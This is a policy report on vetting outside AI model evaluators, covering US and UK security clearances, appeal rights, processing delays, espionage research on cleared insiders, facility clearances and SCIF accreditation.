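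Adjudicators must resolve any doubt in favour of national security. That makes sense when many applicants could do the job, because wrongly refusing one of them does the government little harm. The rule is harder to justify when only a few dozen people have the skill to find a hidden fault in a new model, since refusing one of them might slightly reduce the risk of theft but leave a dangerous ability undiscovered. The guidelines give the adjudicator no way to weigh that second risk.

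After granting a clearance, the government keeps checking the person. It used to repeat the investigation every five years or more, but DCSA ended most of these reinvestigations in June 2026. Under continuous vetting, automated systems search criminal, financial and other records and alert security officials to new problems. About 984,000 contractor employees are enrolled in DCSA's main programme, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. Companies complain that DCSA sets no deadline for resolving an alert. Some employees keep working in trusted positions while an alert is open but cannot move to a new contract. Evaluators change projects often, so an old debt or a mistaken police record could repeatedly keep them out of tests.

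### Clearance levels and special access

A US clearance covers information at its own level and below. Some information requires additional approval, and the Energy Department has its own system for nuclear secrets.

| Authorisation | What it opens | New investigation tier |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Information classified as Confidential | Moderate |
| Secret | Secret and Confidential information | Moderate |
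| Top Secret | Top Secret information and below | High |
| Access to sensitive compartmented information (SCI) | Particular intelligence programmes, or "compartments", each with its own approval | High |
| L (Energy Department) | Confidential Restricted Data, less sensitive categories of nuclear material, and other information up to Secret | Moderate |
| Q (Energy Department) | Restricted Data up to Top Secret, the most sensitive nuclear material, and other information up to Top Secret | High |

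An agency has to nominate a cleared person for a compartment of Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), so SCI is not a level above Top Secret. Some agencies also require a polygraph test. Contractors find even the nomination slow. At a March 2026 meeting of a government advisory committee on industrial security, industry members said there had been no progress on the problems for over a year (NISPPAC, 2026).

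The authorisation an evaluator needs depends on the test. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities may draw on signals intelligence and need SCI access. A test for nuclear weapons knowledge may produce Secret Restricted Data, for which the Energy Department requires a Q clearance. An evaluator with a Top Secret clearance from another agency could therefore still lack the authorisation to judge whether a model's bomb design would work. Much of the work on an unclassified model needs none of these authorisations.

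### The British equivalents

The UK's two main clearances are Security Check (SC) and Developed Vetting (DV). SC is for people who need regular, unsupervised access to Secret material, and allows occasional supervised access to Top Secret material. Officials check the applicant's criminal record, credit history and any records held by MI5, the domestic security service. DV allows regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. It adds a closer review of the applicant's finances, a long personal interview, and interviews with referees.

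SC is roughly comparable to a US Secret clearance and DV to a Top Secret one, although the checks differ. In past years, the UK vetting service has aimed to complete most routine SC cases within 25 working days and most DV cases within 95. At that speed, an SC application would take about five weeks, much less time than a contractor's US Secret clearance.

British applicants also need a sponsor. *NSVS Portal Guidance Notes* makes sponsors responsible for identifying the need for vetting, confirming the applicant's identity and passing on security concerns from personnel records. A sponsor can ask to transfer a clearance from another organisation or to share it, which would help an evaluator who works for several bodies. According to the *SC guidance pack for applicants*, officials can also grant a clearance with restrictions, or revisit a specific concern after 18 months to two years. Such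 a restriction could keep an evaluator away from one subject or client while allowing other work.

AISI can sponsor its own staff because it is part of a government department. A private British evaluator that works only for developers has the same problem as an American one.

### Refusal, appeal and *Egan*

If a US adjudicator intends to refuse or withdraw a clearance, the person normally receives written reasons and can reply, hire a lawyer and appeal within the agency. Contractor employees have somewhat stronger rights, which grew out of *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which the Supreme Court ruled that defence officials had no clear authority to withdraw an aeronautical engineer's clearance on the word of witnesses he could not question. President Eisenhower then created a hearing procedure for contractor employees. Most of them can now take their case to an administrative judge at the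 Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, and then to an appeal board.

The Energy Department also offers a hearing before an administrative judge and a further appeal. Its *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2016) allows new evidence only at the hearing, where the judge can question witnesses about it. An applicant who finishes treatment after the hearing therefore cannot present evidence of it to the appeal panel.

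The courts offer little further help. *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) concerned Thomas Egan, a labourer at a base in Washington State that serviced Trident missile submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because of his criminal convictions, his failure to disclose some of them, and his past drinking problems. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. He appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews the dismissal of federal employees.

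The Supreme Court held five to three that the board could not examine whether the Navy was right to refuse the clearance. It reasoned that no one has a right to a clearance, and that granting one requires predicting a person's future conduct, which outsiders are poorly placed to judge. The board could still check whether the job required a clearance and whether the Navy had followed the proper procedures.

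*Egan* concerned an administrative board, but lower courts have applied its reasoning to themselves and generally refuse to reweigh the evidence about a person's trustworthiness. They may still hear a complaint that an agency broke its own rules. In *Webster v. Doe*, also decided in 1988, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring constitutional claims because Congress had not clearly prohibited them. Courts disagree about how far that exception extends to clearances, and the question has become more urgent as presidents have withdrawn clearances from political opponents.

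The Court in *Egan* also said that judges should not intervene unless Congress has specifically provided otherwise. Congress could therefore give AI evaluators a right to court review if it created a vetting scheme for them. Without such a law, an evaluator who suspects that officials refused a clearance because of an unwelcome finding would usually have to persuade the same agency to reverse the decision.

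Even a successful appeal may take many months. If a sponsor drops a contractor employee during the case, the process normally stops without a ruling, and the unresolved concerns stay on record, where the next sponsor can find them.

### Waiting times, backlog and cost

The latest figures differ greatly depending on whose cases they cover. The table combines the Performance Accountability Council's figures for the whole government with DCSA's figures for contractors, as ClearanceJobs reported them.

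| Average time in days | Secret or Moderate | Top Secret or High |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor applicants, whole process, all cases | 197 | 243 |
| Contractor applicants, initiation | 21 | 20 |
| Contractor applicants, investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Contractor applicants, adjudication | 117 | 126 |
| Whole government, whole process, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 |
| Government target for the whole process | 40 | 75 |

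The contractor averages are the better guide for private evaluators because they include the slowest tenth of cases, and evaluators with foreign colleagues or years abroad are likely to wait longer than average. The government-wide average for High cases fell from 205 days to 148 in a single quarter, but the data may be unreliable. GAO found that 86% of the timeliness statistics it analysed from the 2024 fiscal year were inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Agencies say they have since corrected the main error, but much of what they told Congress from 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

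Pending investigations at DCSA fell from 259,000 in late 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, then rose to 121,000 by mid-year. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a higher total of over 152,000 for the same quarter and attributes the rise partly to alerts from continuous vetting. Cases in which investigators had to follow up an alert rose from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter, so closer monitoring of people who already have clearances is competing with new applications for staff.

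Automation may help with part of the process. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes DCSA's use of AI to make very small decisions that it then passes to a human. But for contractors, adjudication now takes longer than investigation. Even if the investigation were instant, an applicant for a Top Secret clearance would still wait about 146 days.

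Money is a smaller obstacle. According to Jones's post on a job board's blog, *Why a Cleared Req Sits Open for 90 Days*, DCSA charges $5,890 for a Tier 5 investigation in fiscal 2026, or $6,240 on the defence price list, including adjudication. The agency that orders the investigation pays. The sponsor loses more by having an employee who cannot yet do the work. Investigating both US members of the example team would cost about $12,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

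**Interim clearances.** Officials can grant temporary access before the investigation ends. DCSA's *Interim Clearances* says that the agency routinely considers every applicant submitted by a cleared contractor for an interim clearance, which generally lasts until the investigation is complete. Officials base the decision on a clean questionnaire, a fingerprint check and a few quick record searches. A person with complicated foreign ties will often have to wait for the full process, and applicants cannot appeal a refusal. An interim Secret clearance does not give access to Restricted Data or compartmented intelligence, so it would not be enough for a nuclear test.

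The government separately makes "preliminary determinations", which let people start a job before vetting is complete. From April to June 2026, these took an average of 11 days for Moderate positions and 24 for High ones among agencies that reported. About 80% of workers start this way, although the council had data from only about half of agencies. Starting a job does not by itself give someone access to classified files, but a government evaluator could begin on the unclassified parts of a test.

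### Who could sponsor an evaluator

A government agency is the most realistic sponsor under current law. CAISI, for example, could hire an evaluator or sign a contract for classified testing. ODNI's directive covers consultants, experts and grant recipients as well as employees, so an agency doesn't have to put every evaluator on its permanent staff.

An agency could also clear a whole company before giving it substantial work. Vincent (2026) reported in *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* that the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, plans to do this for startups. A company would share information about its products under a low-cost prototype contract. If DCSA approved it, the unit would hold the company's facility clearance for a set period, probably longer than a year. DCSA says it now clears such companies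 five to six times faster because it checks their staff, buildings and other requirements at the same time. An equivalent programme for AI evaluators would solve much of the sponsorship problem without a new statute, although their staff would still need personal clearances.

Clearance can be slow even with a government sponsor. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). A sponsoring agency also has considerable power over the evaluator, because it can end the contract and with it the need for a clearance. This power matters most when the agency wants to use the model and would prefer a favourable result.

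The developer could get evaluators cleared faster if it already has a facility clearance, a classified contract and staff who know the procedure. It could bring them in as consultants or subcontractors, and DCSA would consider them for interim clearances. But the developer would have to show that the evaluators needed classified information for the government's work. It could show this for a model tuned on intelligence reports, but not for an ordinary commercial model.

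The developer would also have the most troubling power over the evaluator, because it could end an assignment after a critical report, leaving the evaluator without a sponsor and less useful to the next client. The Energy Department's rules forbid contractor managers from using security procedures to retaliate against people who exercise their legal rights. But an evaluator would struggle to prove retaliation if the developer said the project had finished. A developer-sponsored clearance is therefore a poor choice for independent evaluation, even where it is lawful.

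**A new accrediting body** could vet evaluators in advance and keep a list that any developer could choose from. No private body can grant US clearances today, so Congress or the president would have to create an official role for it. Two existing arrangements suggest this is possible. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for people who run critical infrastructure, such as power companies, so it can share threat information with them even if they have no classified contract. The Energy Department's clearance procedures in the eCFR cover "other persons designated by the Secretary of Energy" as well as employees and contractors.

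This option would be the slowest to set up and probably the fastest afterwards, because evaluators could wait for their clearances between tests. It would require an exception to rules like the Energy Department's ban on building a pool of cleared people. No single developer could end an evaluator's clearance, but the accrediting body could exclude someone from the whole field. That body would therefore need an appeals process and funding that did not come mainly from the companies being tested.

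*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes vetting adapted to sensitive AI capabilities among the areas that need joint work by government and industry. Its ten most important priorities, which came from interviews and a workshop with experts, include several measures that protect the weights directly, such as tamper-resistant hardware, but not this kind of vetting.

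### The example team's calendar

Suppose the developer starts a four-week test on 4 January 2027, the model needs classified handling, and a cleared sponsor files everyone's paperwork that morning. At the average speed for contractors, initiation takes until 24 January, so the investigation begins with one week of the test left.

| Team member | When access might begin |
|---|---|
| US engineer who once held a clearance | Possibly within days or weeks if it lapsed recently; otherwise the same dates as a new applicant |
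| US postdoctoral researcher | About 20 July for Secret or 4 September for Top Secret; sooner with an interim clearance |
| British academic | No ordinary US clearance |
| Chinese citizen at a US university | No ordinary US clearance |

How long the engineer waits depends on the time since their last cleared job. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) takes about two days to accept a cleared person who moves between its organisations. After a short break, an agency may be able to restore the clearance without starting over. After more than five years away, the engineer would need initial vetting again.

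For the postdoctoral researcher to be cleared by 4 January, the sponsor would have had to apply for a Secret clearance by about 21 June 2026 or a Top Secret clearance by about 6 May. The developer may not have known by then what the model could do or when it would be ready. Applying earlier would not have helped the two foreign members, because they would still face the citizenship rules. Unless the researcher receives an interim clearance, the test will probably start with one person or none.

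Longer assignments would help, and the embedded evaluators whom AI companies promised in September 2026 might stay with a developer throughout a model's training and release. Even so, waiting for a Top Secret clearance would, on average, take up two-thirds of a one-year posting. A sponsor would do better to start with unclassified black-box testing and meanwhile apply for clearances for the few people whose later work would need them.

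## How much protection vetting gives

The security argument for vetting outside evaluators rests on three premises:

1. Outside evaluators add a real risk that someone will steal a model's weights.
2. Vetting removes much of that risk.
3. Vetting adds something that technical limits on access do not.

Most of the evidence concerns whether vetting works, and it comes from spies in government, not from AI companies.

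### The risk that evaluators add

AI companies already expect foreign states to target their staff. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times investigation into their response. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence agencies for roles monitoring its own employees. In a filing before its stock-market listing in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that people had sought jobs there under false identities and that state-backed actors might pressure staff after they join.

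An evaluator with similar access would be a similarly useful recruit. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) counts contractors among the insiders who might steal or alter a model, possibly with a foreign government's help. It also notes that some insiders use versions of a model without the usual safeguards. White-box evaluators often need such versions too.

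The risk that outside evaluators add depends on how many people can already access the weights. If 400 employees have access and everyone is equally likely to steal the weights, adding four evaluators raises the risk of theft by 1%. Vetting only the evaluators would then leave 99% of the total risk unchanged. Evaluators could add more risk than this, because the developer knows less about outsiders and one compromised evaluator might work on several companies' models. They could also add much less if they work for a few weeks through a connection that prevents copying.

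There appears to be no public case of an outside evaluator stealing a frontier model's weights. LLaMA's weights did leak after Meta gave copies to approved outsiders. Outside evaluators therefore plausibly add risk when they hold their own copies of the weights, but this is more doubtful when they work on the developer's machines.

### Cleared people who became spies

The US Defense Department has studied disloyal insiders since 1986, when it set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC). John Walker, a Navy radioman who handled codes, had just been found to have spied for about 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), PERSEREC's largest public study, covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences. Its data come from press reports, court records and books.

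Herbig classes 186 of the 209 as classic spies, meaning that they passed controlled national security information to a foreign government or tried to. Of these, 134 (72%) held a clearance when they began spying. Another 10 used a former clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice who had access.

The 72% figure isn't strong evidence against vetting, because few people can reach secrets without a clearance. Millions of Americans held clearances during those decades, so the known spies were a tiny fraction of cleared people. But that small fraction isn't strong evidence for vetting either, because most people would probably not have become spies even without vetting.

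An investigation before someone gets access can find only what is already there, so it is more useful to ask when the offenders became malicious. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019), another PERSEREC study, examined 83 people who took Defense Department material without authority, were arrested after November 1985 and were convicted by the end of 2017. Nine had chosen a job or career in order to steal. There was no evidence of such a plan for the other 74, and Jaros and colleagues conclude that the overwhelming majority became malicious after joining. Public sources may miss some early intentions, but the difference between nine and 74 is large enough that the conclusion is probably right.

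In 20 of the 83 cases, a setback at work, such as a demotion or the loss of a clearance, contributed to the decision. An investigation completed before the setback could not have found the resulting grievance.

Motives have also changed. The table shows each motive as a share of all the motives Herbig recorded, grouped by the period in which the offence began. Many offenders had more than one motive.

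| Motive | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 41% | 45% | 28% |
| Divided loyalties | 17% | 14% | 22% |
| Disgruntlement | 17% | 17% | 15% |
| Ingratiation (a wish to please someone) | 6% | 9% | 16% |
| Recognition or ego | 2% | 5% | 13% |
| Thrills | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Coercion | 7% | 2% | 2% |

Investigators look for debts and embarrassing secrets partly because a foreign service could exploit them. But coercion has become rare among known cases, and debt is a poor guide to who will sell secrets. Money was the most common motive among the 83 people studied by Jaros and colleagues. It motivated 40 of them, yet only 21 of the 83 had behaved in a way that matched the adjudicative guideline on finances. Jaros and colleagues infer that the motive was usually greed, which doesn't show up in a credit check as debt does.

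Foreign ties look more informative. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers*, written for the Defense Security Service, covers 148 American offenders from 1945 to 1998. At least 39% had foreign relatives, a substantially higher share than among all cleared people, according to Fischer, who gives no figure for that group. Among offenders recruited by a foreign intelligence service, the share was 70%. But the relative played no part in most recruitments, and most of the relatives lived in or came from friendly countries. Investigators therefore have reason to ask more questions about an applicant with foreign relatives, but little reason to presume disloyalty.

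Heuer's *The Insider Espionage Threat*, an undated article for the same agency, estimates that about 75% of cleared offenders over two decades either volunteered to spy or were recruited by a friend who had. Screening for contact with foreign agents does little to stop someone who has not yet made contact.

Vetting should work better against people whom a foreign intelligence service recruited before they applied, and it sometimes has. Glenn Shriver, an American who had studied in Shanghai, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers to seek a US government job with access to secrets. He failed the Foreign Service exam twice, then applied to the CIA and hid the payments and contacts. Federal agents arrested him in 2010, before he had seen any classified documents.

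Ana Montes passed security vetting and spied for Cuba. Cuban intelligence recruited her while she was a graduate student, and her training in 1985 included practice polygraph tests. She became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on Cuba and passed secrets to Havana for about 17 years.

James Fondren's position was closer to an evaluator's. After retiring from the Air Force, he started a consulting business whose only client was Tai-Shen Kuo, a businessman who paid $800 to $1,500 for each of Fondren's papers and passed them to a contact in China. Fondren visited China as Kuo's guest and met the contact. He had been doing this work for several years when, in 2001, he took a job with the US military's Pacific Command and regained his Top Secret clearance. Some of his later papers contained classified information. A freelance evaluator could easily receive a similar offer to write harmless-sounding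 reports, and officials would have to recognise the client as a front.

### Snowden and Teixeira

The best-known recent leakers were cleared too. Edward Snowden worked for the CIA and then as a contractor at the NSA, where his job as a systems administrator gave him unusually wide access. He downloaded an estimated 1.7 million documents, gave material to journalists and fled to Hong Kong in May 2013. Herbig leaves him out of the statistics because he has not been tried, but describes him as growing more disillusioned as he saw more of the agencies' surveillance. An investigation before he started could not have uncovered objections to programmes he had not yet seen.

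Snowden's case is a warning about evaluators who come to believe that a developer or government is hiding something dangerous. Vetting can check whether they have been honest in the past, but not what they will do when their conscience conflicts with a secrecy agreement.

Jack Teixeira, the airman who shared documents about the war in Ukraine in online chat rooms, showed warning signs before he got his clearance. His school suspended him in 2018 after a classmate reported remarks about weapons and racial threats, and local police then refused him a firearms permit. The Air Force still gave him a Top Secret clearance in 2021. Colleagues later saw him taking notes from intelligence he did not need for his job, and superiors warned him twice before his arrest in April 2023. Air Force investigators found that some members of his unit had deliberately withheld the full details of this behavior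 from security officials.

A stricter adjudicator might have refused Teixeira a clearance, so his case partly supports careful vetting. But his colleagues had more direct evidence than any background investigator could have, and cutting off his access after the first warning would have prevented much of the damage.

### False alarms when spies are rare

Even an accurate test will mostly flag innocent people if very few of those who take it are guilty. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) illustrates this with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies. It assumes an accuracy index of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen spy would look more deceptive than a randomly chosen loyal employee 90% of the time. The council considered this better than anyone could expect of a real polygraph.

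An agency can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. The table compares two settings.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Loyal employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Chance that someone who fails is a spy | about 1 in 200 | about 1 in 20 |

The sensitive setting catches 80% of the spies and wrongly flags 16% of the loyal employees. Since only 0.1% of employees are spies, the chance that a person who fails is a spy is:

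(0.80 × 0.001) ÷ (0.80 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999) ≈ 0.005, or 0.5%

The agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. The strict setting reduces the false alarms to 39 but misses most of the spies.

Suppose AI developers drew on a pool of 200 evaluators with the same proportion of spies. The expected number of spies would be 0.2, and the sensitive setting would flag about 32 loyal evaluators. If all four members of the example team were loyal, there would be about an even chance that at least one would be flagged.

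Evaluators might be a more attractive target than the average government employee. If one in 100 were a spy, far fewer innocent people would fail the test for each spy it caught, but there would still be about 20.

The same calculation applies to any screening method. For half of the people flagged in the original example to be spies, a method that catches 80% of spies could wrongly flag only eight of the 9,990 loyal employees. No comparable accuracy estimate appears to exist for background investigations. Their important advantage over the polygraph is that investigators can check facts. They can confirm or rule out an undisclosed payment from a foreign government, whereas a raised heart rate has many possible causes.

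The council recommended that agencies, if they use polygraphs at all, treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. It accepted that the test might still deter spies and prompt confessions, but warned that too much faith in screening could lead agencies to relax other precautions. An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving cleared evaluators looser access to the weights.

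### Insider cases at technology companies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for China's benefit. He joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said that in 2022 he began copying confidential files about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. He pasted the material into a notes program on his work laptop and converted it to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection.

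Ding was a Chinese citizen, so the ordinary rules for US clearances would have excluded him, and every loyal Google engineer with Chinese citizenship, without any investigation of character. A background investigation in 2019 would have come about three years before the thefts and might have found nothing. Later checks would have had a better chance of catching him, because cleared people must report foreign travel and outside work, although Ding could have lied about both.

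North Korean workers have used stolen American identities to get remote jobs at hundreds of US companies. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired one as a software engineer for its internal AI team. KnowBe4 had interviewed the applicant four times by video and run a background check, which found no problem because the identity belonged to a real person. The company discovered the deception when the new employee started loading malicious software onto a company laptop.

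A clearance investigation would very probably have caught this impostor, since it includes fingerprinting and, at higher levels, interviews with people who know the applicant. A much cheaper in-person identity check would very probably have caught the impostor too, so hiring fraud of this kind is a good reason to verify evaluators' identities but only a weak reason to require full clearances.

In October 2026, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Even if the accusation is true, it is unclear whether vetting would have helped. A background investigation might have found an existing foreign connection or a history of breaking rules, but not a grudge that developed afterward. Sweeping meeting rooms for devices would work regardless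 of the motive.

### Missing evidence and continuous vetting

All these studies count only offenders whom the authorities caught and publicly identified. Herbig accepts that there are undoubtedly others. The most skilful spies are the most likely to be missing, so the data may exaggerate how often insiders are impulsive or careless. Agencies also keep some cases quiet to protect their methods.

These data don't measure deterrence. A person with something to hide may never apply for a clearance, and a cleared person may stay honest for fear of being caught. Heuer considers this fear, along with moral values and loyalty, one of the main reasons betrayal is so rare. If that is right, vetting may prevent many thefts that a database of offenders can't record. But nobody knows how much of the deterrence comes from the investigation and how much from criminal law or computer monitoring.

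There is also no comparison group of uncleared people with the same access. To measure the effect of vetting directly, a government would have to give secrets to some people without investigating them, which no government would do. Many employees of AI companies handle valuable secrets without a clearance, so they come closer to such a group. But the companies vet staff in their own ways and don't publish enough about insider incidents to allow a comparison. Jaros and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to private companies.

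Most offenders turned after joining, but supporters of clearances can fairly reply that many of these offenders worked before continuous vetting. Such vetting could now catch people whose records show an arrest or a large new debt after they receive a clearance.

How much this helps depends on whether future offenders leave such records. Fischer found that more than 42% of the older group had abused drugs or alcohol. Of the 83 offenders Jaros and colleagues studied, only 12 matched the alcohol guideline and only 12 the drug guideline, while 25 matched the criminal conduct guideline. The periods and definitions differ, but the newer figures suggest automated checks of public records would miss many offenders.

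In 32 of the 83 cases, someone noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of those someone reported it. In 21 cases, the offender had told someone other than an accomplice or handler about the thefts. A developer could apply this finding without requiring clearances, by giving its staff and evaluators a trusted way to report concerns, but security officials would still need to act on the reports.

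Continuous vetting would add little for an evaluator on a four-week test, because their circumstances would seldom change much in that time. It would be more useful for evaluators embedded with a developer for a year or more, who might acquire debts, foreign contacts or a grievance against the company. Of these, only debts are likely to appear in an automated search.

### What vetting adds to technical limits

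Delaney and colleagues divide insider risk into means, motive and opportunity. In their scheme, vetting provides evidence about motive, while access controls and monitoring reduce opportunity. Even an evaluator who wants to sell the weights can't do so if the controls prevent copying. Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect the weights even while the model is running. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth in importance among all security priorities, ahead of vetting.

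Technical limits do less to protect what people remember. Ten of the offenders in the study by Jaros and colleagues memorised information to pass on and never physically removed anything. Robert Hoffman, a retired Navy submarine technician, wrote out secrets from memory for undercover FBI agents he believed were Russian. Vetting therefore has a clear role in protecting what evaluators learn about defeating a model's safeguards.

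Controls can also fail, and someone has to run them. Snowden's job as an administrator let him collect far more material than an ordinary analyst could have reached. His equivalents at an AI company are the engineers, mostly employees, who can change access rules, turn off the logs or export the weights. If a developer can thoroughly vet only a few people, it should start with these engineers, followed by any evaluator who must hold a copy of the weights. Evaluators who only query the model, or work on it through an interface that prevents copying, are a much lower priority.

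## Cleared organisations and accredited rooms

A cleared evaluator still can't take classified work back to an ordinary office. The US government separately approves the organisation that employs the evaluator, the room where the work happens and the computers that process the data. A white-box test of a classified model would need all three approvals.

| Approval | What officials examine | What it permits |
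|---|---|---|
| Facility clearance | The organisation's owners, managers and foreign ties | The organisation may have access to classified information |
| Accreditation of a room | Walls, doors, alarms, leaking signals and working procedures | People may use, store or discuss classified material there, as the accreditation specifies |
| Authorisation of a computer system | Hardware, software, connections and users | The system may process classified data up to a set level |

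Despite its name, a "facility clearance" applies to an organisation rather than a building. Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance* that DCSA bases the decision on who owns and controls the organisation. An organisation needs further approval to keep classified material on its premises, and about 40% of cleared facilities hold no such material. An evaluation company could likewise get a facility clearance and send its staff to work in someone else's secure rooms.

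### Clearing the organisation

The industrial security rule, published in eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, requires a government agency or an already cleared contractor to sponsor an organisation for a facility clearance. The organisation cannot apply for itself. It must be located in the United States, exist under US law and have a record of lawful conduct. A British nonprofit therefore could not get a US facility clearance, even if the government thought highly of its staff.

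The senior manager, the facility security officer and the official responsible for insider threats must all have personnel clearances. The security officer, who runs security day to day, and the insider-threat official must also be US citizens. One employee can hold more than one of these posts, which helps small organisations. DCSA decides which other managers and directors need clearances and which the organisation may formally exclude from classified information.

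DCSA charges no fee and publishes no processing time. It receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages of paperwork a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, according to Jones. Common faults include unclear ownership charts and vague answers about foreign contracts. If the managers have no clearances, the organisation usually has to wait until they get them. Officials can grant the organisation an interim clearance at their discretion.

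An agency can also request a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract, but it must explain the compelling need and formally accept the risk. This would suit an evaluator hired for one classified test, but another agency could not rely on the clearance for a different test. An organisation may not use any facility clearance in its advertising, so an evaluator could not promote itself to AI developers as government-cleared.

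Clearance also doesn't guarantee good security. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports that DCSA carried out over 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations and over 1,000 open vulnerabilities at cleared contractors. Many of these may have been minor, but a developer would still need to check how a cleared evaluator stores its passwords and test results.

### Foreign donors and directors

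Officials must also decide whether an organisation is under foreign ownership, control or influence. They consider the source and extent of any foreign interest, the sensitivity of the information, the organisation's record of compliance and any history of espionage against the United States. If they find such influence, the organisation is ineligible until it takes measures that satisfy them.

The remedies in eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) depend on how much power the foreign interest has.

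| Foreign interest | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Income, loans or contracts, with no ownership | Reduce or diversify foreign income, end an agreement, or separate the unit that does classified work |
| Shares without a right to a board seat | A board resolution excluding the shareholder from classified information |
| A right to a board seat, but no control | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared US citizen as an outside director |
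| Ownership or control | A special security agreement, which denies the owner a board majority and usually requires further approval for the most sensitive categories |
| Ownership or control, where the owner gives up its votes | A proxy agreement or voting trust, under which cleared US citizens vote the foreign owner's shares |

The organisation may also need a technology control plan, with badges, escorts and separate work areas to keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see. Under the agreements in the last three rows, it must set up a permanent security committee of the board, and officials must meet that committee at least once a year.

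These remedies assume an ordinary company with shareholders. Suppose a US nonprofit evaluator has 15 staff and five directors, two of them British, and gets 60% of its income from a Swiss foundation. It has no shares, so there are no foreign shareholders whose votes could be handed to a proxy. Officials would look instead at whether the foundation can influence the evaluator's decisions, for example by appointing directors or threatening to withdraw a grant. The rule's list of factors doesn't set a percentage of foreign income that is automatically too high.

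This nonprofit could probably become eligible, but it would have to change. It could exclude the British directors from classified matters and make the US directors responsible for security. It might also move the classified work into a separate unit or a US subsidiary. Its dependence on one foreign donor would be harder to fix. Officials could ask for proof that the nonprofit could survive without the foundation, and the easiest replacement funding to find may come from US agencies and AI developers. Reducing foreign influence could therefore make the evaluator more dependent on the organisations whose models it tests.

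A nonprofit with mostly US donors and one foreign director would be much easier to clear. A nonprofit whose chief executive is a foreign citizen would probably have to replace them, because the senior manager must hold a clearance.

### What a SCIF requires

A SCIF is necessary only for sensitive compartmented information. For other classified material, the Defense Department commonly uses "open storage areas", which have reinforced walls, heavy doors, special locks and alarms like a SCIF, but lack its full protection against leaking radio signals. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) describes both types of room and notes that people must leave personal electronic devices outside. A classified test of a model could use an open storage area if it did not involve sensitive compartmented information.

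Intelligence Community Directive 705, published in ODNI's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010), allows people to process, store, use and discuss compartmented information only in an accredited SCIF. The head of an intelligence agency, or an official they appoint, accredits each room before anyone uses it. The agency can waive a requirement if it documents why the exception is necessary for its mission, but the accrediting official cannot approve the waiver.

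The detailed standards cover several kinds of protection:

- **Construction.** Walls, doors, ducts and pipes must resist intruders and stop sound from escaping.
- **Access.** Locks, alarms and entry controls keep out anyone without approval.
- **Leaking signals.** Computers and cables give off faint electromagnetic signals that an eavesdropper may be able to turn back into data. Protection against this, known as TEMPEST, can include metal shielding, filtered power lines and fibre-optic cables.
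- **Devices.** Phones, smart watches and personal laptops stay outside. Medical devices and aids for people with disabilities need special arrangements, for which GAO has called for clearer guidance.

A government specialist reviews the plans and decides which TEMPEST measures the room needs to keep signals from leaking. The accrediting official or a deputy then inspects the room and checks documents on its design and operating procedures. Under ODNI's *ICS 705-02*, the accreditation letter must specify whether people may leave material out in the room and whether they may hold classified discussions. Official guidance calls for annual inspections afterwards, according to Government Executive's *Intelligence agencies need to make SCIFs more accessible for employees with disabilities* (2024).

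Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) estimates construction costs at about $500 per square foot for large SCIFs and often over $1,000 for small or complex ones. A 1,000-square-foot suite might therefore cost about $1 million, excluding servers. Everyone who works on the construction must be a US citizen, which limits the choice of builders. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) gives a similar range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot.

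Estimates of the time needed vary more. Plante Moran puts accreditation alone at six to 18 months, while Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Both firms advise clients on property, so they have some reason to stress the difficulty, but even the shorter estimates are far longer than most tests of a model take.

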